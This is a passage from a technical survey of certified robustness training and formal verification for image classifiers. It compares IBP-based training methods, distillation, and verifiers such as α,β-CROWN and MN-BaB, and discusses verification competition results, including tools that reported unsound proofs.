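| STAPS | 77.05% | 66.09% | 64.21% | 51.49% | 35.54% | 35.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

Ten attempts to verify the adversarially trained networks, each on a different image, produced no proofs. That is too few to show that their verified accuracy is near zero, since it could still be as high as a quarter. But De Palma's adversarially trained seven-layer network, which was about as accurate at 2/255, had a verified accuracy of only 1.2%.

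The gap is smaller on networks that verifiers can handle after adversarial training. Liu, Zhao and colleagues' medium convolutional network, trained with PGD at 8/255, had 69.5% clean accuracy and 51% verified accuracy at a radius of 2/255. These results are fairly close to those for IBP in the table, although the test covered only 200 images and the training budget was four times the radius. MTL-IBP has much higher clean and verified accuracy. The main advantage of the mixed losses may be that they let a verifier handle a larger, more accurate network.

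The budgets in the table are not strictly equal either. For verification at 2/255, the best SABR and STAPS networks had a training budget of 3/255, and MTL-IBP used a radius of 2/255 for its bounds and 4/255 for its attack. The PGD and EDAC networks had a budget of exactly 2/255. A larger budget would probably have helped them a little, but not by anything near 60 points on a network of this size.

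All six certified methods tend to fail on the same images. At 2/255, verification succeeded for all six networks on 4,311 of the 10,000 test images and for none on 2,350. If the networks failed independently, these counts would be about 507 and 35. Some images thus seem hard for any method of this family.

No comparison this direct exists for residual networks. The certified residual networks that Müller, Serre and colleagues verified at 8/255 in 2021 classified at most 37% of images correctly, so even the plain seven-layer network with IBP is much more accurate. On the larger residual networks of the 2022 competition, the α,β-CROWN team needed a weight of at least 95% on the certified loss, so the tiny weights that work on the seven-layer network may not work on deep residual networks.

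### Why the mixture matters most at small budgets

Moving from IBP to MTL-IBP raised verified accuracy by 8.4 points at 2/255 but by only 0.1 points at 8/255. Clean accuracy rose by 11.3 and 5.8 points, respectively. The best coefficients also differed, with Mao and colleagues using $\alpha = 0.01$ at 2/255 and $\alpha = 0.5$ at 8/255. De Palma and colleagues had found similar values a year earlier.

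At a small radius, a strong verifier can make up for loose interval bounds. Mao and colleagues verified each of their 2/255 networks with three methods of increasing strength:

| Training | Interval bounds | CROWN-IBP bounds | Branch and bound (MN-BaB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

Interval bounds prove almost nothing about a network trained with MTL-IBP, but including them in the training loss keeps the network tractable for branch and bound. Between 1.5% (from random samples) and 3.4% (from interval bounds) of its ReLUs are unstable at 2/255. Müller, Eckert and colleagues measured 65.5% by interval bounds for a PGD-trained network. Giving the bounds a small weight in the loss therefore removes most of the instability, and a larger weight mainly lowers accuracy.

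At 8/255 the relaxation gaps are larger and more ReLUs are unstable, so branch and bound can compensate for less of the looseness in the bounds. Training has to keep the bounds much tighter, and the mixed loss ends up close to pure IBP. A better loss could also recover less accuracy, roughly the difference in accuracy under attack between EDAC and IBP, which is 16 points at 2/255 and 7 at 8/255.

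The CIFAR-10 images alone do not explain the limit at 8/255. In 2022, SortNet, a network built from L-infinity distances instead of weighted sums and ReLUs, had already reached 40.4% verified and 54.8% clean accuracy at that budget. At 2/255 it did much worse than the mixed losses, with 56.9% verified and 67.7% clean accuracy.

### How much tuning matters

Comparing a single pair of accuracies can mislead, because each of these methods can trade clean accuracy for verified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, therefore compared whole Pareto fronts, the sets of networks that no other network beats on one accuracy without losing on the other. For each method, they ran an automatic search over 300 training configurations, estimated verified accuracy with fast bounds, and then ran α,β-CROWN on a selection of the best networks.

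At 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP made up the whole combined front. SABR tended to have higher clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP the highest verified accuracy by a small margin. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the front, including plain IBP and CROWN-IBP, and the differences were modest. The older methods had also been poorly tuned. CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy at 2/255 rose almost six points above the best earlier result, partly because Kaulen and colleagues restored the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the interval loss.

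They chose settings on the test set, as is usual, then measured how much this inflates the results. When they repeated the search with a separate validation set, every front was worse. Published verified accuracies in this field, including those in CTBENCH, are therefore somewhat higher than they would be on new images. The difference between certified and adversarial training is far larger than any effect of tuning, so this bias can't explain it.

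The MTL-IBP networks that Kaulen built for the 2026 competition are the strongest so far at 2/255. The standard version has 83.54% clean and 66.04% verified accuracy, and the verifier timed out on 6.6% of images. A wider version has 85.37% clean and 60.28% verified accuracy, with timeouts on 14.3% of images. Counting every timed-out image as robust gives an upper bound on robust accuracy of about 72.6% for the standard network and 74.6% for the wider one, so the wider network might be more robust despite its lower verified accuracy.

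### Distilling from an adversarially trained teacher

Another way to recover accuracy is distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, applied this to certified training in a method called AD-CERT. The teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same seven-layer architecture, and its weights stay fixed. The student minimises

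$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{ver}},$$

where $P$ stands for the predicted class probabilities. The attack perturbs the image for the student only. The student thus learns to give the attacked image the probabilities that the teacher gives the original one.

Up to a constant, the first term is the adversarial training loss with the teacher's probabilities in place of the label. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas soft labels give the margin a finite target. If the teacher gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 20%, the best difference between their scores is $\ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25$. A smaller margin need not hurt verification, which depends on the size of the margin relative to the looseness of the bounds. For example, multiplying the last layer's weights and constants by ten makes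 both the margin and the looseness ten times as large, so no additional inputs can be verified.

The table compares AD-CERT with the strongest alternatives on this architecture. CC-DIST, De Palma's distillation method from earlier in 2026, matches the values of a hidden layer instead of the class probabilities.

| Method | 2/255: clean | 2/255: verified | 8/255: clean | 8/255: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
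| MTL-IBP (Mao and colleagues) | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-DIST (De Palma) | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned (Ladner and colleagues) | 83.54% | 66.04% | 57.19% | 35.49% |

In June 2026, AD-CERT gave ReLU networks their highest verified accuracy yet, leading by half a percentage point at 2/255 and a third of a point at 8/255. By November, the retuned MTL-IBP had overtaken it at 2/255 on both measures, without a teacher. Melis and colleagues tuned AD-CERT only lightly, so a longer search might put it ahead again.

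Melis and colleagues also compared the distillation methods using the same teacher, settings and verifier. At 2/255, AD-CERT verified 65.2% of images and CC-DIST 59.8%. The most important settings that the two methods share match De Palma's original ones, but the teacher is different. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning of CC-DIST and its teacher could narrow the 5.4-point gap. AD-CERT's verified accuracy is half a point above De Palma's result for CC-DIST, which has over two points more clean accuracy. The small lead for AD-CERT at 8/255 is better supported. Over three training runs, AD-CERT averaged 35.8% verified accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and CC-DIST 34.7%.

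The most informative experiment removes the interval loss and trains the student by distillation alone. At 2/255, this student had 88.6% clean accuracy and 73.6% under AutoAttack, close to its teacher's 88.7% and 72.4%. Adding the interval loss with a weight of just 0.01 lowered the student's scores to 79.2% and 68.4%, but gave a verified accuracy of 65.1%. The nine-point loss in clean accuracy therefore comes from making the network verifiable rather than from making it resist attacks. The teacher's own robustness seems to matter little, at least at 8/255, where using a teacher that had only standard training lowered the student's verified accuracy by half a point.

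### A study that finds the opposite

Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, conclude that certified training works on MNIST but fails on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training does far better. Their system first attacks each image and then tries to prove robustness with α,β-CROWN. They report these percentages of verified images on CIFAR-10, from 512 random test images per radius:

| Training | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
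|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82 | 55 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| IBP, budget 2/255 | 78 | 51 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| PGD, budget 8/255 | 94 | 90 | 80 | 67 | 58 |

At a radius of 0.006, about 1.5/255, PGD training is ahead of IBP training by 67% to 1%. But the PGD network had four times the training budget of the IBP network, and a budget well above the radius makes proofs easier. The architecture is also unusual because it has no convolutions or residual blocks. It applies the same small fully connected layers repeatedly, and each repetition widens the interval bounds.

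Deshmukh and colleagues suggest that interval bounds become useless with 3,072 input values, four times as many as on MNIST. But IBP reached 56% verified accuracy in CTBENCH with the same number of inputs and the same budget, which rules this out as a general explanation. In *Veriphi*, the IBP network did slightly worse than the network with standard training at most of the radii tested, so IBP training most likely didn't work on this architecture.

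The percentages themselves are doubtful. *Veriphi* defines an image as verified only if the lower bound on the true class's score exceeds the upper bounds on all other scores. A misclassified image can't meet that condition, so verified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. The PGD network would therefore need a clean accuracy of around 94% or more after training at 8/255. At that budget, the seven-layer convolutional network in CTBENCH had 78.7%, and Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 had 84.1%. *Veriphi* does not report the clean accuracy of its network, which is fully connected and has roughly 200,000 parameters. Even with standard training, the fully connected network of Müller, Serre and colleagues classified only about 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

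The program therefore probably did not count correct labels as the definition requires. It may have checked only that the predicted label stays the same, right or wrong, or it may have left out misclassified images. In the first case, a network that gave every image the same label would score 100%.

The MNIST results have a more basic fault, which is that the verified share mostly rises with the radius. For the IBP network, it is 18% at a radius of 0.01, 47% at 0.04, 77% at 0.06, 78% at 0.08 and 75% at 0.1. The PGD network shows the same pattern, rising from 30% to 65%. For a fixed network and test set, the share that is truly robust cannot rise with the radius. Drawing new random images for each radius would shift the figures by only a few points, too little to explain a rise of 60. Either the networks or the way of counting must have changed between radii, or the program has an error.

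The comparison between PGD and standard training on CIFAR-10 is still usable, because both networks went through the same program and the percentage of images verified falls as the radius grows, as it should. At a radius of 0.008, the program verified 58% of images for the PGD network and none for the standard one. This agrees with the other evidence that adversarial training at a large budget makes a small network easier to verify, but it doesn't help much in judging certified training at an equal budget.

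## How far have stronger verifiers closed the gap?

In 2018, Xiao and colleagues found that proofs about adversarially trained networks were rare even on MNIST. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth et al., 2018) reported the best verified bounds up to then on MNIST and CIFAR-10. By 2022, MN-BaB had almost closed the gap between proofs and attacks at 1/255 on ResNet6-B, but a wide gap remained on the more accurate ResNet6-A and the slightly larger ResNet8-A.

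### The dual method of 2018

Exact verifiers could then handle only small networks, so Dvijotham and colleagues gave up exactness for speed. They treated verification as a search for the largest violation of a property, subject to equations that tie each layer to the one before. They replaced each equation with a penalty that is zero for any values the network can produce, so the new maximum can't fall below the true worst case. Without the equations, the maximization splits into a separate one-variable problem for each unit, with a simple exact solution.

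Suppose the violation is $a - z$, where $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and $z$ lies in $[-1, 1]$. The true maximum is 1, at $z = -1$. If $a$ may take any value in $[0, 1]$ regardless of $z$, the maximum is 2. Adding the penalty $\lambda(\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - a)$ lowers this maximum to 1.5 for $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and to the exact value, 1, for $\lambda = 1$.

The method improves the multipliers $\lambda$ step by step and can stop at any time with a valid bound. But for ReLU networks, the best multipliers give the same bound as the triangle relaxation, so the convex relaxation barrier applies to this method too.

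### Optimised slopes and split constraints

A verifier can also tune the slopes $\alpha$ of CROWN's lower lines. Basic CROWN sets them by a fixed rule, whereas α-CROWN adjusts them all by gradient ascent on the bound. For the earlier example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \tfrac12x + 0.2$ with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, basic CROWN uses $\alpha = 1$ and gets −0.3. With a general slope the bound is $0.2 - |\alpha - \tfrac12|$, so lowering $\alpha$ in steps of 0.1 makes the bound positive at the fourth step and exact at the fifth. α-CROWN tunes the bounds of the hidden layers in the same way. It still relaxes each ReLU separately, so it can't pass the barrier without a search.

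When a verifier combines linear bounds with a search, it can lose the benefit of splitting into cases. In the case $x \ge 0$ of the same example, the ReLU equals $x$ and the difference is $\tfrac12x + 0.2$. If the verifier minimises this over the whole interval, including the negative half that the case excludes, it gets −0.3 again, so the split doesn't improve the bound. With a single input, the verifier could fix this by shortening the interval. But a split on a hidden ReLU restricts a complicated combination of colour values, and CROWN's last step minimises over the full box of colour values, including those the split excludes.

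β-CROWN solves this by subtracting $\beta x$, with $\beta \ge 0$, from the function it minimises. Since $\beta x$ is never negative within the case, the result is still a lower bound, and $\beta = \tfrac12$ gives the exact minimum of 0.2. Ferrari and colleagues point out that completeness depends on these terms. Once the verifier has split every ReLU, the network is linear in each case, but the bounds are exact only with the best values of $\beta$.

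### Joint constraints in MN-BaB

MN-BaB adds a third set of multipliers, $\gamma$, for constraints that link several ReLUs in one layer. In the earlier example with $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, separate triangle relaxations allow $a + b$ to reach 3, although the true maximum is 2. To bound $-a-b$ from below, MN-BaB can add $\gamma(a + b - 2)$, which is never positive for values the network can produce. With $\gamma = 1$, the sum is −2, so the verifier gets the exact bound without splitting either ReLU.

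After backward substitution through all layers, the full bound is

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1,\;\beta\ge0,\;\gamma\ge0}\; A\cdot x_0 - \epsilon\,\|A\|_1 + d,$$

where $A$ and $d$ now depend on $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Every allowed choice gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve all three by gradient ascent.

The multipliers also help choose the next split. A large $\gamma$ marks a joint constraint that strongly affects the bound, and MN-BaB splits the ReLU with the greatest total influence through such constraints. A second rule divides this total influence by the estimated computation the split requires. A split in an early layer requires more computation because the verifier has to recompute the bounds of all later layers.

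### What each part contributes

In 2022, Ferrari and colleagues switched these parts on one at a time. ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B share an architecture, but ResNet6-B had twice the training budget. The table shows how many of the first 100 test images were proved robust at 1/255, and the average time per image. "Standard rule" is the splitting rule of Bunel and colleagues.

| Search | Joint constraints | ResNet6-A | Time | ResNet6-B | Time |
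|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | 30 | 0.4 s | 58 | 0.7 s |
| none | yes | 39 | 13 s | 61 | 4 s |
| standard rule | no | 42 | 247 s | 61 | 78 s |
| standard rule | yes | 47 | 213 s | 63 | 66 s |
| constraint-based rule | yes | 51 | 186 s | 65 | 52 s |
| constraint-based rule with costs | yes | 55 | 171 s | 67 | 38 s |
| *Ceiling from attacks* | | *75* | | *71* | |

The full verifier proves robustness for 25 more images than the plainest version on ResNet6-A but only nine more on ResNet6-B, mainly because the plainest version leaves fewer images unproven on ResNet6-B. Of the images that resist attack, it leaves 45 unproven on ResNet6-A and 13 on ResNet6-B. The improvements settle a slightly larger share of these on ResNet6-B (69%) than on ResNet6-A (56%).

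The stronger training of ResNet6-B helped more than all the verifier improvements combined. The simplest verifier proves robustness for 58 images on ResNet6-B in under a second each, while the full verifier does so for 55 on ResNet6-A and takes almost three minutes each.

The joint constraints cut the number of subproblems by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but with the standard rule they added only five proofs on ResNet6-A. Each further split can double the number of cases, so a thousandfold reduction allows only about ten more splits along every path. Each subproblem also takes longer to solve with the extra constraints.

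Search helps little when the initial bounds are far too loose. In 2021, plain CROWN verified 0.24% of images on ResNet-4B at 2/255. In 2022, α,β-CROWN verified only 0.8% on a network with the same architecture and training budget. De Palma's results show the problem remained in 2026.

### Three verifiers on CIFAR-10

Ferrari and colleagues also compared MN-BaB with ERAN and β-CROWN in 2022. ERAN combines joint constraints with an exact solver for part of the network. The table gives verified accuracy and average time, for 100 images on the residual networks and 1,000 on the convolutional ones:

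| Network | Radius | Ceiling | ERAN | β-CROWN | MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8-A | 1/255 | 70% | 11% (363 s) | 18% (497 s) | 23% (371 s) |
| ResNet6-A | 1/255 | 75% | 45% (115 s) | 52% (263 s) | 55% (171 s) |
| ResNet6-B | 1/255 | 71% | 66% (49 s) | 67% (106 s) | 67% (38 s) |
| ConvBig | 2/255 | 55.0% | 48.2% (128 s) | 50.3% (55 s) | 51.5% (37 s) |
| ConvSmall | 2/255 | 48.1% | 47.2% (54 s) | 46.3% (18 s) | 45.8% (18 s) |

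By 2022 the gap had almost disappeared on ConvSmall, where ERAN comes within one point of the ceiling. But ConvSmall classifies only 63% of unperturbed images correctly. Ferrari and colleagues concluded that such networks had become less useful for testing new verifiers and that research should move to more accurate, less regularised networks. Verifiers differ much more on ResNet8-A, where MN-BaB verifies more than twice as many images as ERAN.

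### Cutting planes and clipping

A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that every real state of the network satisfies but some states in the relaxation violate. MN-BaB's joint constraints are one kind. GCP-CROWN (2022) lets CROWN-style bounds use general cuts, including those that constrain which ReLUs are active, and BICCOS (2024) derives cuts from the branch-and-bound search.

In the earlier example, $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)$ are each at most 4. Let $s_a$ be 1 if the first ReLU is active and 0 otherwise, and likewise $s_b$ for the second, so that $a \le 4s_a$ and $b \le 4s_b$. If the search has shown that no counterexample has both ReLUs active, any counterexample must satisfy $s_a + s_b \le 1$. This gives $a + b \le 4$, whereas the separate limits allow 8. The verifier can use the cut $s_a + s_b \le 1$ in all other branches, so it doesn't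 have to rule out the same combination again.

Clip-and-Verify, which the α,β-CROWN team added in 2025, removes parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a counterexample. Suppose two inputs lie in $[-1, 1]$ and a score difference is at least $2x_1 + x_2 + 1.5$. This bound can be as low as −1.5, so it does not prove that the difference is always positive. But a counterexample can exist only where $2x_1 + x_2 + 1.5 \le 0$, which requires $x_1 \le -0.25$ and $x_2 \le 0.5$. The verifier can therefore discard almost three quarters of the square and compute tighter bounds on the rest.

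Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that clipping more than halved problem size and running time in proofs that neural controllers are stable. Those problems have far fewer inputs than a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values. A bound of this kind shortens the interval of a single colour value only if the bound misses zero by less than that value alone can contribute. Clipping can also tighten the bounds of hidden units, which probably matters more for images.

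### Residual networks in the 2025 and 2026 competitions

The residual networks in recent competitions classify CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet images. They come from the 2022 competition. The α,β-CROWN team trained them with a budget of 1/255, mostly on certified loss and partly on adversarial loss. Two CIFAR-100 networks and one TinyImageNet network remain in use, each with eight residual blocks. The larger CIFAR-100 network is almost a standard ResNet-18.

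Each benchmark has 200 instances with a limit of 100 seconds. The team removed images that plain CROWN could verify, so the solved shares understate how many images are provable overall. Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues give these numbers of proofs and counterexamples:

| Tool | CIFAR-100, 2025 | CIFAR-100, 2026 | TinyImageNet, 2025 | TinyImageNet, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100 + 29 | 127 + 33 | 137 + 38 | 139 + 38 |
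| Vibecheck | – | 125 + 33 | – | 139 + 39 |
| NeuralSAT | 87 + 25 | 104 + 33 | 116 + 37 | 100 + 36 |
| PyRAT | 61 + 25 | 88 + 31 | 68 + 35 | 75 + 35 |

α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the CIFAR-100 instances in 2026, up from 64.5% a year earlier, but hardly improved on TinyImageNet. The comparison between years is rough, since the organisers may have drawn different images. PyRAT also moved from a machine without a graphics processor to one with one. Vibecheck was new in 2026 and came second overall. Its two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

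The size of residual network that a verifier can handle still depends on how the network was trained. With mostly certified training at 1/255, verifiers can now handle a network close to ResNet-18 in 100 seconds per image. With adversarial training alone, the closest match between proofs and attacks at 1/255 is on ResNet6-B, which has about 10,000 ReLUs. Verification took 38 seconds per image in 2022. In 2021, Müller and colleagues proved robustness on a PGD-trained ResNet-18, but only at a radius of 1/500.

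### Where the difficulty lies now

Kaulen built the Challenging Certified Training benchmark from six MTL-IBP networks for the 2026 competition, and it is among the hardest for current tools. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of its 60 instances, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. Kaulen had chosen 18 of the instances because α,β-CROWN had already timed out on them.

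The results also suggest that the proofs depend on search. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, runs a PGD attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, with no search afterward. It found 11 counterexamples, as many as the best tools, but no proofs. It ran without a GPU, so some of its failures may be timeouts. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, by contrast, it proved 120 instances, one fewer than α,β-CROWN.

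One might expect the largest radius to be the hardest, but the full test sets show the opposite:

| Networks | Radius | Timeouts, standard | Timeouts, wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 6.6% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 2.4% | 4.0% |

At a radius of 8/255, training has to make the bounds so tight that the verifier has little left to do. Many of the hardest tasks are therefore on the most accurate networks, at the small radii where verifiers first succeeded. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the timeouts alone add up to almost 35 days of computing. Ladner and colleagues cite Kaulen's warning that such computing times are becoming a major bottleneck, because a better network is of limited value if the proofs can't be finished.

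Some unsolved tasks may need a better attack rather than a better proof method. On one instance for which α,β-CROWN gave no answer, Vibecheck found a counterexample in about four seconds.

How a network represents its function also affects how hard it is to verify. The ReluSplitter benchmark contains networks rewritten to compute the same outputs with more unstable ReLUs. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 of its instances, while SuperSimple solved 52. Strong verifiers can therefore overcome at least some of the looseness in the bounds that comes from a network's representation rather than its behaviour.

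### Wrong verdicts

A higher count of proofs is progress only if the proofs are correct. The table for CIFAR-100 omits the highest count from 2025, which was NNV's. NNV claimed 190 proofs, compared with α,β-CROWN's 100, and no counterexamples. At least 19 of NNV's claimed proofs must conflict with the 29 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN reported. NNV still lost no points under the organisers' strict rule and won the benchmark.

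Kaulen and colleagues attribute this to rounding, which made some counterexamples fail when the organisers replayed them on different hardware. The organisers therefore calculated a second ranking that accepted violations within a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. In that ranking, NNV received 19 penalties, and its score fell from 1,900 points to −1,140. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain some of the false claims. In 2026, NNV reported 93 proofs on CIFAR-100, and no other tool's results contradicted them.

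SoundnessBench, a benchmark with planted counterexamples, exposed similar errors. All 50 of its instances in 2025 had a counterexample, and α,β-CROWN found every one. NeuralSAT nevertheless claimed to have verified 12 of the instances, and CORA 18. None of these claims drew a penalty under the strict rule, but with the tolerance, the two tools' total penalties rose by 12 and 18. The 2026 rules for borderline counterexamples respond to such cases.

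In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances in a benchmark of small CIFAR-10 vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT won the benchmark, but the designers had removed images with known counterexamples, so there were none to check its proofs against. The result is open to doubt because ACT proved only 35 instances on CIFAR-100 and received ten penalties for wrong answers on two other benchmarks.

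Rounding can also affect the proof. CROWN's last step includes a sum of 3,072 products, one per colour value. In 32-bit arithmetic, each operation can be off by about six parts in 100 million. If the absolute values of the products add up to 30, the worst-case total error is about 0.005, though errors usually cancel and the total is far smaller. A verifier that accepts any bound above zero could therefore accept one whose exact value is slightly negative. A search adds to the risk because it stops splitting a case as soon as its bound turns positive, and wrongly closing one case can make it miss a counterexample.

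A verifier can guard against rounding errors by rounding every bound in the safe direction, though this makes it somewhat slower. PyRAT's developers state that their tool is sound under rounding on ordinary processors, but they don't claim this for graphics processors, which they used in the 2026 competition. Networks built to exploit rounding, like those of Szász and colleagues, remain a separate danger.

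Known errors are rare among the strongest tools. In the competition's 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances and received one penalty, on SoundnessBench, while Vibecheck and PyRAT received none. But these counts include only errors that another tool or a known answer exposed. Ladner and colleagues therefore want the competition to eventually require verifiers to produce a proof for every claim of robustness.
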